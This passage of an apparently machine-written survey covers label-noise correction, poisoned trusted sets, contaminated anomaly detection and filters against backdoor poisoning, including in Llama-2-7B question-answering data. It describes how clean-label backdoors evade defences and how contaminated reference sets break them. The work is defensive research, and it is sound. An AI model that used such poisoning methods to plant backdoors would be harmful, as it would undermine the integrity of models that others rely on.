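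In practice, forward correction often does worse than filtering, and researchers usually blame errors in the table T. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the method the exact table. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose early in training, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

The loss on a single picture explains the fall. For a picture labelled "class 1", the loss is −log(0.3 + 0.5p), which is lowest when the network is certain of class 1 (p = 1), even though the table implies that the label may be wrong. The correction works only while the network has to fit many similar pictures in the same way. Once it can fit each picture separately, it memorises the labels as it would without the correction.

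Feng and colleagues also compared an exact table of how often each kind of labelling error occurs with a perfect filter that finds every correctly labelled example. The filter gave higher accuracy when each image had one label, but the gap narrowed as the number of labels per image rose to ten.

Limiting what the network can memorise helps a lot at high noise rates. Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on a frozen, pretrained encoder, using forward correction and blended images. On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, it reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix. But at 20% noise it reached only 88.1%, eight points below DivideMix, and on Clothing1M it scored 61.9%, seven points below ordinary training.

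### Gold loss correction

A trusted set removes the need to guess which inputs are anchor points. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) proposed gold loss correction, which uses verified labels to estimate T.

1. Train a network on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its predictions. If the average for verified dogs is 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", those numbers become the dog row of T.
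3. Train a new network, using forward correction on the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

The table below gives test error averaged over label corruption levels from 0 to 100%, with 5% of the training set (2,500 images) trusted. Under "flip" noise, all mislabelled examples from a class get the same wrong label.

| Dataset and noise | No correction | T from noisy labels alone | Gold loss correction | Trusted images only |
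|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% | 82.4% |

Trusted images added almost nothing on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, because the correct label is usually still the most common one. They helped greatly with flip noise, because a few dog images with verified labels can show that "cat" is wrong even when most dog images are labelled "cat". In this sense, the method is a practical approach similar to semi-verified learning.

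With flip noise on CIFAR-10, raising the share of trusted images from 5% to 25% cut the error only from 6.6% to 6.1%. A single table of mislabelling rates for the whole dataset can't describe instance-dependent noise. If blurry dogs are mislabelled more often than sharp ones, the table will overstate the rate for sharp dogs and understate it for blurry ones.

### Learned reweighting and its rivals

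Trusted examples can also guide training without an estimate of T. Learned reweighting uses them to decide how much each untrusted example should count. In the well-known method MW-Net, a small second network converts an example's loss into a weight. At each step, the method makes a trial update to the classifier with the current weights and measures the updated classifier's loss on the trusted set. It then adjusts the weighting network so that the trial update would have lowered that loss further, and makes the real update with the new weights. Examples gain weight if they change the classifier in the same direction as the trusted ones.

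MW-Net doesn't need a hand-chosen loss threshold, but it still weights each example only by its loss, so plausible wrong labels cause the same problem as they did for Co-teaching.

*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) compares MW-Net with methods that use trusted images in other ways. Each method had 5,000 trusted images from CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy at the end of training with a noise rate of 60%.

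| Method | Use of the trusted images | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 59.9% | 70.2% | 39.7% |
| MW-Net | Learn weights | 57.0% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| FasTEN | Estimate T repeatedly | 70.0% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| L2B | Learn how to blend given and predicted labels | 80.2% | 89.2% | 74.2% |
| Closed-loop correction | Learn to correct labels | 84.6% | 93.0% | 85.2% |

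MW-Net's final accuracy was below that of ordinary training in two of the three tests. It also looks poor next to the much simpler option of training only on the trusted examples. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 68.7% this way, using a different network and 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images. The comparison by Lin, Liu and Zhou would be easier to interpret if it included this control.

Closed-loop correction trains a small network to predict an example's true label from its features and noisy label. Because trusted images have no noisy labels, the method first simulates these labels with a classifier trained on the untrusted data. Any one round of corrections may be bad, so the method blends the original label with the corrections from every round so far, using the proportions that work best on held-out trusted images.

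The blending matters most when trusted images are scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, removing it lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 47.1% with 5,000 trusted images, and from 43.5% to 21.5% with 1,000.

### A bad label can have a bad replacement

Many methods that correct labels use one number to decide both how much to distrust the given label and how much to trust the network's own prediction. When DivideMix blends the two, for example, if a label looks 80% likely to be wrong, the prediction gets 80% of the weight, whether or not it is any good.

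Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured how often a network's replacement labels were correct on CIFAR-100N, a dataset that contains human labelling errors. Among the images whose given labels looked most likely to be correct, the replacement matched the given label 99.7% of the time, but only 74.7% of the replacements were correct. The network had learned the annotators' mistakes, so its agreement with their labels was not independent evidence that the labels were right.

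Their remedy, TRACE, scores the given label and its replacement separately. Suppose the given label has a reliability of 0.2 and the network's top prediction, the replacement, has a probability of only 0.4. The replacement's weight is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 instead of 0.8. After rescaling, the given label gets 38% of the weight and the replacement 62%. The example also counts for less in training, because neither source is reliable.

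On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, this raised the accuracy of replacement labels from 72.9% to 84.7% for suspect images that were in fact mislabelled. On CIFAR-100N, the accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 60.4%. TRACE uses no trusted examples. It evaluates replacement labels using the network's own confidence, which can't reveal a mistake the network has learned thoroughly.

Even when there is strong evidence that a label is wrong, several replacements can be almost equally likely. Suppose that, for a picture labelled "cat", the network's prediction and T together imply a 46% chance of a dog, 44% of a deer and 10% of a cat. The label is probably wrong, but replacing it with "dog" would be wrong more than half the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, therefore push the network towards the most likely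 class in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, which is only two percentage points here.

This still depends on an accurate table. With the true table T, 3.2% of the total push went towards wrong classes. The share was 5.1% with a table estimated by *Dual T* and 6.8% with one estimated from anchor points. On CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise, accuracy was 75.4% with the true table and about 71% with either estimate.

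A small audit would measure the accuracy of the replacements more directly. If someone checks 200 randomly chosen replacements and 150 are right, the estimated accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of about three points.

### When the trusted set is contaminated

The methods so far assume that every trusted example is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences perform when some trusted examples are contaminated.

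| Defence | Trusted examples | Bad ones among them | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | 1 | 99.95% of poisons caught | 3.1% caught |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% detection score | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 100 | 20 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% |

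The frequency detector detects poisoned images, while MNTD detects backdoored models, a task on which random guessing would score 50%. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse try to remove a backdoor from a trained model by adding a reconstructed trigger to some trusted images and retraining the model to classify them correctly. If a few of the trusted images have the real trigger and the attacker's label, the retraining also reinforces the backdoor.

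I-BAU failed at 0.8% contamination, the frequency detector and MNTD at 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. The failure point given in the paper's abstract, less than 1%, therefore applies only to I-BAU. MW-Net, the only one of the five aimed at label noise, was much more robust. With a fifth of the trusted labels wrong, training with MW-Net still gave accuracy 12 points higher than training without a defence.

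A trusted set drawn from the untrusted data is quite likely to be contaminated. With ε at 1%, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poison. Careful inspection should lower that risk, so Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can spot poisons. The 48 professional annotators mentioned at the start of this report came from three labelling companies. Each examined 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned by a single attack, and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

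The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons when only the label had changed, and 11% when both the image and the label had changed. When only the image had changed, they missed 86%, as noted earlier, which is close to the 90% they would be expected to miss by flagging a tenth of the images at random. At that miss rate, inspecting the sample of 100 would lower the chance of a hidden poison only from 63% to about 58%. The annotators also flagged about 9% of the clean images by mistake.

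Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels across, and people might notice more in larger pictures. Still, a quick look at each image is not enough to rule out clean-label attacks on a trusted set.

### Meta-Sift

Automatic selection has often been no better. Zeng and colleagues adapted five existing outlier scores to pick the 1,000 images that ranked as cleanest in a poisoned CIFAR-10, and several did worse than random selection on some attacks. One method chose the images nearest to a reconstructed centre of each class. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it picked from the target class were poisoned.

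Meta-Sift searches for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. If the first part is clean, the second should contain the poisoned examples, because a model trained only on clean data has not been trained on the trigger or the attacker's labels.

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. Train it for another epoch, together with a weighting network like MW-Net's. The weighting network learns to give low weights to examples that the classifier fits badly when it trains on the others.
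3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to get several pairs of networks. Use each pair to score randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of every image.
4. Average the scores and keep the highest-scoring images from each class.

In all 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons. Most of these attacks poisoned between 10% and 33% of the target class, so random selection would have included many poisons. When I-BAU used images selected by Meta-Sift as its trusted set, it cut the success rate of a BadNets backdoor on traffic signs to 10.7%, about as low as with a truly clean set. With randomly selected images, the backdoor still succeeded 96.6% of the time.

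Meta-Sift works partly because finding a few clean examples is easier than filtering a whole dataset, since it can leave thousands of other clean examples behind. In tests on traffic signs, its selection stayed nearly free of poisons only up to about 5% of the dataset, which is enough for a trusted set but too little for training a good model. The method also assumes that poisons are a minority in each class. Two attacks designed with full knowledge of the method raised the poisons' scores but failed to get any into the top 1,000.

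### How SAGE uses verified poisons

Trusted clean examples show only what normal data look like, so a defence that relies on them must treat anything unusual as suspect. SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues, also uses examples verified as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, its reference set has 20 clean images (two from each class) and two poisoned ones. Earlier defences typically assume 100 to 1,000 clean examples, and one, De-Pois, assumes 10,000.

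Twenty-two images are far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE learns to measure similarity from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. It trains an encoder by hiding the labels of some images and predicting them from a vote among similar ones. The encoder learns to give images of the same class similar features. SAGE then freezes the encoder and uses the same kind of vote to label images as clean or poisoned.

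Each reference image votes with a weight of exp(τs), where s is its similarity to the suspect image, from −1 to 1, and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes the suspect image if the verified poisons have at least half of the total weight. Here is an invented vote with τ at 13:

| Reference images | Similarity to the suspect image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poison A | 0.8 | 32,860 |
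| Poison B | 0.7 | 8,955 |
| Clean image, same class | 0.6 | 2,441 |
| Clean image, same class | 0.5 | 665 |
| 18 clean images, other classes | 0.1 each | 66 |

The poisons have 41,815 of the 44,987 total, or 93%, so SAGE removes the image.

The result depends heavily on τ, which SAGE learns while training the encoder. With τ at 3.5, the 18 distant clean images count for much more, the poisons' share falls to 42%, and the image stays. Han and colleagues report both values for what appears to be the same encoder design, 13.05 in a comparison of feature sizes and 3.53 in a comparison of reference sets. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to know which value the detector used.

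### What SAGE catches and what it discards

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Each attack planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and was tested at three strengths of alteration. In each of the nine settings, SAGE caught at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, or up to 2% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean.

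The earlier comparison with Deep k-NN and EPIC used one of these attacks, gradient matching, in which the defender trains the final model from scratch. The table below covers another, Bullseye Polytope at medium strength, in which the defender adapts a pretrained model.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons caught, of 500 | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100% | 94.6% |
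| SAGE | 832 | 496 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 0% | 93.9% |
| Meta-Sift, used as a filter | 1,000 | 84 | 35% | 92.4% |
| EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 15% | 94.6% |

SAGE has by far the best combination of recall and precision, but its advantage is smaller when measured on the final model. Deep k-NN stopped the attack equally well, even though it left about 324 poisons in place. Unlike in the gradient-matching test, EPIC had the highest accuracy of the defences despite discarding 18% of the dataset, probably because a pretrained model needs less data.

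The comparison is unfair to Meta-Sift, which was designed to pick a small clean set, but which Han and colleagues used to remove the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. None of the other filters was given two known poisons, either. Each attack success rate also comes from only 20 runs, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where SAGE removed only 187 images, including 126 of the 250 poisons (50% recall). The attack succeeded in two of 20 runs with SAGE and six without a defence, too small a difference to be sure of. EPIC removed about 40,000 of the 100,000 images and left attack success unchanged.

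Backdoors were harder to stop. The next table shows attack success for four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons. The three Wicked attacks use familiar triggers but poison carefully chosen images.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% |
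| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% |

SAGE did best of these four defences on the Wicked attacks, and kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%. FLARE had lower attack success on all four backdoors, but it greatly reduced accuracy, as described earlier. A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still a serious problem, because an attacker whose trigger fails on one picture can try another.

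### Choosing and protecting the verified examples

The choice of clean reference images mattered more than their number. With the same number of clean images from every class, SAGE found most poisons using two verified poisons and removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With clean images drawn at random regardless of class, it needed about five verified poisons for similar recall and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. (Even with balanced classes, the main tests removed more clean images, between 272 and 505.)

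Balance helps because an image from a class missing from the reference set can lose the vote by accident. If the set contains no clean horse, for example, a clean horse being tested has no close match among the clean images, and a slight resemblance to one of the poisons can decide the result. Covering every class takes more clean images as the number of classes grows. Two per class comes to 20 images for CIFAR-10 and 400 for Tiny ImageNet.

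The two verified poisons may be the hardest part to obtain. With ε at 1%, a perfect inspector would need to examine 200 random images on average to find two. Annotators who miss 86% of the poisons would need to examine about 1,400, and would also flag well over 100 clean images. Han and colleagues suggest that verified poisons could come from forensic experts or from investigating an earlier attack. SAGE is therefore best suited to a defender who already knows of an attack and has found part of it.

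A mistake in verification could make the defence fail. If the inspector in the worked vote had marked Poison A as clean, the poisons' share of the weight would have fallen from 93% to 20%, and the suspect image would have stayed. Han and colleagues didn't test reference sets with such mistakes, even though they cite evidence from Zeng and colleagues that other defences are very sensitive to them.

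SAGE also wasn't tested against attacks designed to evade it. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder or the reference images would struggle to manipulate the votes directly. But SAGE assumes that the undiscovered poisons resemble the verified ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this might weaken the attack, or combine two attacks so that examples of one are little help in finding the other. Testing SAGE with verified poisons from one attack and undiscovered poisons from another would be a simple way to measure how much this matters.

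## What if the data assumed to be normal contain anomalies?

Anomaly detectors usually learn from unlabelled examples of normal operation and give a high anomaly score to anything different. The whole training set is in effect a trusted set, though often no one has checked it. In *SoftPatch+*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the supposedly flawless training images in BTAD, a dataset of factory products, and found many with small scratches.

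### How a hidden anomaly becomes normal

Anomaly detectors model normal data in different ways. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal examples near a central point in feature space, and scores new examples by their distance from it. An autoencoder trained on normal examples reconstructs them well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. PatchCore stores features from small patches of normal images, and scores a new patch by how far its features are from the nearest stored features.

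If a scratched patch enters PatchCore's memory, similar scratches will have a close match and a low anomaly score. PatchCore makes this likely because it fills its memory by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already stored, and a scratched patch is far from almost all others. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (Chae, Wang and Qin, 2026) tested this with defects in 5% of the training images and room in memory for 1% of the patches. Defective patches were 16 to 41 times as common in the memory as in the training data. At the upper end, about 41% of all defective patches were stored.

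Anomalies hidden in the training data mainly make similar anomalies harder to detect. Wang and colleagues measured this on MVTecAD, a set of factory photographs, using AUROC, the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one. With 10% contamination, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4% when the test set excluded the planted defects, but 77.8% when the test set included them and the training set held slightly shifted or rotated copies. With 40% contamination, AUROC under the second setup was 23.9%, far worse than guessing. PatchCore compares test images with stored training data, so a defect with a stored copy can look more normal than a new good product, which never matches the stored ones exactly.

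Copies of the same photograph are an extreme case, though defects do recur on production lines. The 40% rate is also less realistic than it sounds. Wang and colleagues justify it by citing a survey by Song and colleagues for the claim that up to 38.5% of products may be defective, but in the survey that figure is the share of wrong labels in the Clothing1M dataset.

### Softer boundaries, refitting and latent outlier exposure

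Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, sort earlier responses to contamination into three groups. One uses a softer boundary, which lets a chosen share r of the N training examples fall outside the normal region. If s is an example's anomaly score and Q is the score at the boundary, the loss is

Q + (1/rN) Σ max(0, s − Q).

Suppose there are ten examples, r is 20%, and the boundary is at 1, with two examples outside it that score 4 and 6. The loss is 1 + (3 + 5)/2 = 5, which is the average of the two outlying scores. The loss therefore depends mainly on the most suspect examples, although the aim was to limit their influence.

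Filter-and-refit methods apply the idea of trimmed loss to anomaly scores, which discards whatever the suspects could have taught the detector.

*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes latent outlier exposure (LOE), which uses the suspected anomalies as negative examples. LOE needs two losses with opposite effects. With Deep SVDD, the normal loss is d², where d is an example's distance from the centre, and the anomaly loss is 1/d². Minimising the normal loss pulls the example towards the centre, and minimising the anomaly loss pushes it away.

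1. For each example in a batch, subtract the anomaly loss from the normal loss. At d = 2 the result is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, and at d = 0.5 it is −3.75.
2. Treat the share α with the highest results as anomalies.
3. Update the network with the anomaly loss on those examples and the normal loss on the rest, then move on to the next batch.

A softer version applies half of the normal loss and half of the anomaly loss to each suspected anomaly. For Deep SVDD, the combined loss is lowest at a distance of d = 1 from the centre, so training moves uncertain examples toward a middle distance.

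Once trained, the detector scores new examples with the normal loss alone, because future anomalies may not resemble those hidden in the training data. Qiu and colleagues report improvements over both ordinary training and filter-and-refit on image, video and tabular data.

LOE needs an assumed contamination rate, α. If α is set to 10% but the true rate is 2%, at least 8% of the training examples are normal ones that the network learns to treat as anomalies, whereas a filter would only have left them out of training.

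### RoCA

RoCA applies the same idea to time series, such as server loads or pump readings, which it cuts into short windows. An encoder turns each window into features, and a second network reconstructs those features from a summary. RoCA treats the original and the reconstruction as two views of the window and pulls both towards one centre:

normal loss = 2 − s(original, centre) − s(reconstruction, centre),

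where s is the similarity used in contrastive learning, from −1 to 1. Two views that are close to the centre are also close to each other, so the loss combines one-class and contrastive training. Unlike ordinary contrastive learning, it doesn't push different examples apart, since most are normal and should stay together. A separate term stops the network from giving every window the same features.

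The anomaly loss is 4 minus the normal loss. RoCA trains with the normal loss alone for a few epochs. It then ranks the windows in each batch by score and applies the anomaly loss to the highest-scoring share.

Mou and colleagues compared RoCA with versions that ignored contamination or used a softer boundary. The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten runs. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the precision of the detector's alarms and R is their recall.

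| Dataset | Known anomalies in training data | Contamination ignored | Softer boundary | RoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOps, cloud services | 3.24% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 50.1% |
| UCR, various sources | 0% | 56.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| SWaT, water treatment | 0% | 15.8% | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| WADI, water distribution | 0% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 14.5% |

AIOps is the only dataset with known contamination, and RoCA has the best score on it. On UCR, whose training data are clean, ignoring contamination works slightly better. Mou and colleagues suspect that SWaT and WADI contain unnoticed noise, but there is no count of it, so the gains on those datasets could have another cause.

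Mou and colleagues also added up to seven times the original number of anomalies to AIOps, bringing contamination to roughly 20%. RoCA's F1 was then 52%, compared with 38% for the version that ignored contamination, though each result comes from a single run. RoCA needs an assumed contamination rate and a weight for the anomaly loss, and its results are sensitive to both. They compared settings by F1, which requires labelled anomalies that many users won't have.

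### Agreement between models trained on different subsets

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, build a filter on the assumption that normal products look alike while defects vary. They split the training images at random into five subsets, train a detector on each, and use every detector to score the whole training set. They then average each image's five scores, keep the 40% of images with the lowest averages, and train a final detector on them.

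Suppose all five detectors give a normal image a score of 0.2. A defective image might get 0.3 from the detector that trained on it but 0.8 from the other four, for an average of 0.7. But a common defect appears in every subset, so all five may learn to score it as normal. Using more subsets leaves fewer anomalies in each, but also fewer normal images to learn from. Five subsets worked best among the numbers tested.

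The tests used Real-IAD, which has 150,000 images of 30 kinds of industrial object, with up to 40% contamination. The filter doesn't need the contamination rate as an input. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% on clean data to 91.5% at 10% contamination, 89.8% at 20% and 87.0% at 40%. SoftPatch, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that removes suspect patches from PatchCore's data, scored higher at 20% and 40%.

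It is unclear how much the filter contributes. All its models use Dinomaly, a strong reconstruction-based detector, but the main comparison doesn't include Dinomaly without the filter. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, tested Dinomaly without the filter on Real-IAD and got 91.4%, 90.0% and 87.8% at the same three contamination rates. These figures are almost the same as those with the filter, though the training settings may have differed.

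Keeping only 40% of the images may be too strict. Chae and colleagues scored each training image by how well patches from other images could account for its own patches. With 5% contamination, keeping the better-scoring half of the images removed almost all defective patches from the memory and improved defect localisation in all 12 comparisons. Keeping 80% improved localisation further in all 12, even though it left more defective patches in the memory in 11 of them. The stricter filter had probably removed useful variety among the normal images.

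Removing suspect patches wastes less normal data than removing whole images. In a test at 40% contamination, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 44.8% by removing suspect images and 89.6% by removing suspect patches. Most of a defective image is normal, so removing a small fraction of patches can eliminate most of the defective ones, while removing the same fraction of images would leave some defective images in the training data.

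### Memory-Distilled Selection

Memory-Distilled Selection (MeDS), the method by Safarov and colleagues, starts with a rough filter and refines it during training.

1. **Sample many memories.** Build 100 memories, each with a random 10% of the training patches, and average each patch's distance from its nearest match in them.
2. **Distil the scores.** Train a new network to reconstruct image features so that its errors match those averages. Early in training it learns the common, normal patterns better than the rare ones.
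3. **Select and fine-tune.** Continue training on images whose scores are below a cut-off, and update the selection at every epoch.

A small memory makes rare patches easier to detect because it often contains no close match for them. If the memory keeps a random 10% of the training patches, and a defect has only three near-identical patches among them, the memory contains none of the three 73% of the time (0.9³). With 30 such patches, the chance falls to 4%. A normal patch with hundreds of near-copies almost always has a match.

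In step 3, the cut-off starts at the median score, so the network first trains on the half of the images that look cleanest. The cut-off then rises gradually to the median plus the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median). If the scores are spread symmetrically, about three quarters of the images end up in the training set. MeDS doesn't need the contamination rate, but it assumes that most images are normal.

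The table shows how each step affected Dinomaly on MVTecAD at 40% contamination. Average precision measures how well the detector locates defects within an image.

| Version | Image AUROC | Average precision for location |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled memories only | 92.2% | 53.0% |
| With distillation | 98.8% | 56.9% |
| Full MeDS | 99.2% | 68.1% |

Distillation provides most of the improvement in recognising defective images, while fine-tuning on selected images matters more for locating the defect. In the main comparison, Dinomaly without MeDS had an AUROC of 87.4% at 40% contamination. On clean data, adding MeDS lowered the AUROC from 99.6% to 99.4%.

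The test set in these experiments included the defective images planted in the training data, which exaggerates the harm to an unprotected detector. The 40% rate is also doubtful. MVTecAD has 3,629 good training images, so reaching 40% would take about 2,400 defective ones, but the test set they came from has only 1,725 images in total. Either some defective images must have been repeated or the actual rate must have been below 40%. On the much larger Real-IAD, MeDS raised AUROC at 40% contamination from 87.8% to 91.0%. This gain is smaller than the one on MVTecAD, but it is probably a better guide to how much MeDS helps.

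### Contamination in an industrial control system

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much contamination harms ordinary detectors. They trained 11 on SWaT, which contains sensor records from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and attacks. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

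- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** slightly alters the sensor values in some normal records.

The number of added or altered records ranged from 1% to 10% of the original training set. Injecting records at the upper limit contaminates 9.1% of the final set. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for eight of the detectors.

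| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean training data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density compared with nearby records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
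| One-class SVM | Position relative to a fitted boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Fit to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separation by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Injecting 1% of random attack records cut F1 to 0.40 for LOF, 0.34 for KNN and 0.31 for ABOD. At their worst, all three scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that flagged every record would score 0.22, because about 12% of the test records are attacks. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one small noise level.

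LOF, KNN and ABOD score a record by its closest neighbours, so a few attack records in the training data can make similar attacks look normal. PCA and the one-class SVM summarise the whole dataset, which gives each record less influence. The isolation forest did no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed 42% of attacks even when the data were clean.

The experiment split records between training and test sets at random, which probably made the neighbour-based detectors look worse. Moments from the same attack could land in both sets, so an injected record might be almost identical to a test record, as with the copied defects in MVTecAD.

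After each contaminated training run, Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm threshold using clean validation data with correctly labelled attacks, which also favoured the detectors. A plant that has mislabelled attacks in its training records may have the same errors in its validation records. The threshold could then be wrong too, and the losses larger.

### Cleaning the data before choosing a detector

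*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes Bopeto, a filter that cleans the data for any detector. Bopeto trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations and records how closely each reconstruction matches its original. It then takes the standard deviation of the changes in that match from one iteration to the next.

If the match for one example rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.80, every change is 0.10, so the standard deviation of the changes is zero. If the match for another goes from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.60 and then 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.18. Bopeto uses an isolation forest to find unusual values among these standard deviations and removes the corresponding examples.

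Across eight detectors and ten datasets, Masakuna and colleagues report average gains of 11.2% in F1 and 7.3% in accuracy, but the gains were very uneven. In their detailed results for seven detectors, LOF's F1 rose by an average of 27 percentage points, while the autoencoder's rose by two and didn't change on five of the ten datasets. This fits the SWaT results, where LOF was among the detectors most easily harmed by contamination and so could benefit most from its removal.

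Bopeto struggled when contamination exceeded about 23% and anomalies were no longer rare enough to stand out. Contamination reached 41.2% in a dataset of heart recordings. Bopeto kept at least 90% of the normal examples, but it also removed some from uncontaminated data. The user doesn't have to supply a contamination rate, but the isolation forest sets a cut-off internally, so a poor default could remove too much or too little data without the user noticing.

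## Do filters work on training data for language and image-text models?

Most of the filters described so far were designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one class at a time, and ProMix and UNICON take the same number of examples from each class. A set of questions and answers, or of photographs and captions, has no such classes.

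Long outputs also make the loss less informative. A language model's loss on an answer is usually an average over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a 100-token answer contains five planted tokens with a loss of 4 each, while the other 95 each have a loss of 0.5. The average is 0.675, and many clean answers to hard questions will have a higher average loss.

The size of web-scraped datasets also makes filtering difficult. Comparing every pair of examples in LAION-400M would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, and a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would discard about 20 million clean examples. Discarding web data isn't always harmful. Pareek and colleagues cite a test in which a selected 30% of a web-scraped image-text dataset produced a better model than the whole dataset, though that subset was selected for quality rather than by screening for poisoning.

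Pretrained encoders such as CLIP still help the defender, because their features can't have absorbed a trigger from the suspect data.

### Two filters that cluster text

CUBE and GraCeFul look for groups of poisoned examples in text, much as activation clustering does in images. CUBE trains a small encoder, reduces its features to fewer dimensions and groups them with HDBSCAN, a relative of the DBSCAN method used in Telltale. GraCeFul groups examples by their gradients, meaning the change each example would make to the model's parameters. It compresses the gradients with a cosine transform, similar to Telltale's Fourier transform, and with PCA, then merges similar examples into clusters step by step.

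In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both filters on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Both filters stopped almost every attack, but CUBE also removed many clean examples. Its F1 scores imply that only 19% to 55% of the examples it removed were poisons. GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples and caught at least 88% of the poisons.

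A defender rarely knows that there is an attack, so Zhao and colleagues also ran the filters on unpoisoned data. The table shows the share of clean examples that each filter removed.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul's precision therefore depends on the data containing poisoned samples. If there are none, it can split the clean data into groups and discard one, as k-means did in the image tests.

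### How GradSentry scores an example

GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, gives each example its own score instead of clustering the data.

1. Run the pretrained model on a question and its answer, and compute the gradient for the output layer. This layer is a matrix that turns the model's features into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Keep the first eighth of the gradient's rows and the first eighth of its columns, to save time.
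3. Find the 16 largest singular values, which measure the strength of the gradient along its main directions.
4. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
5. Plot a smoothed distribution of the scores for the whole dataset. Set the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
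6. Remove every example above the threshold, then fine-tune the model on the rest.

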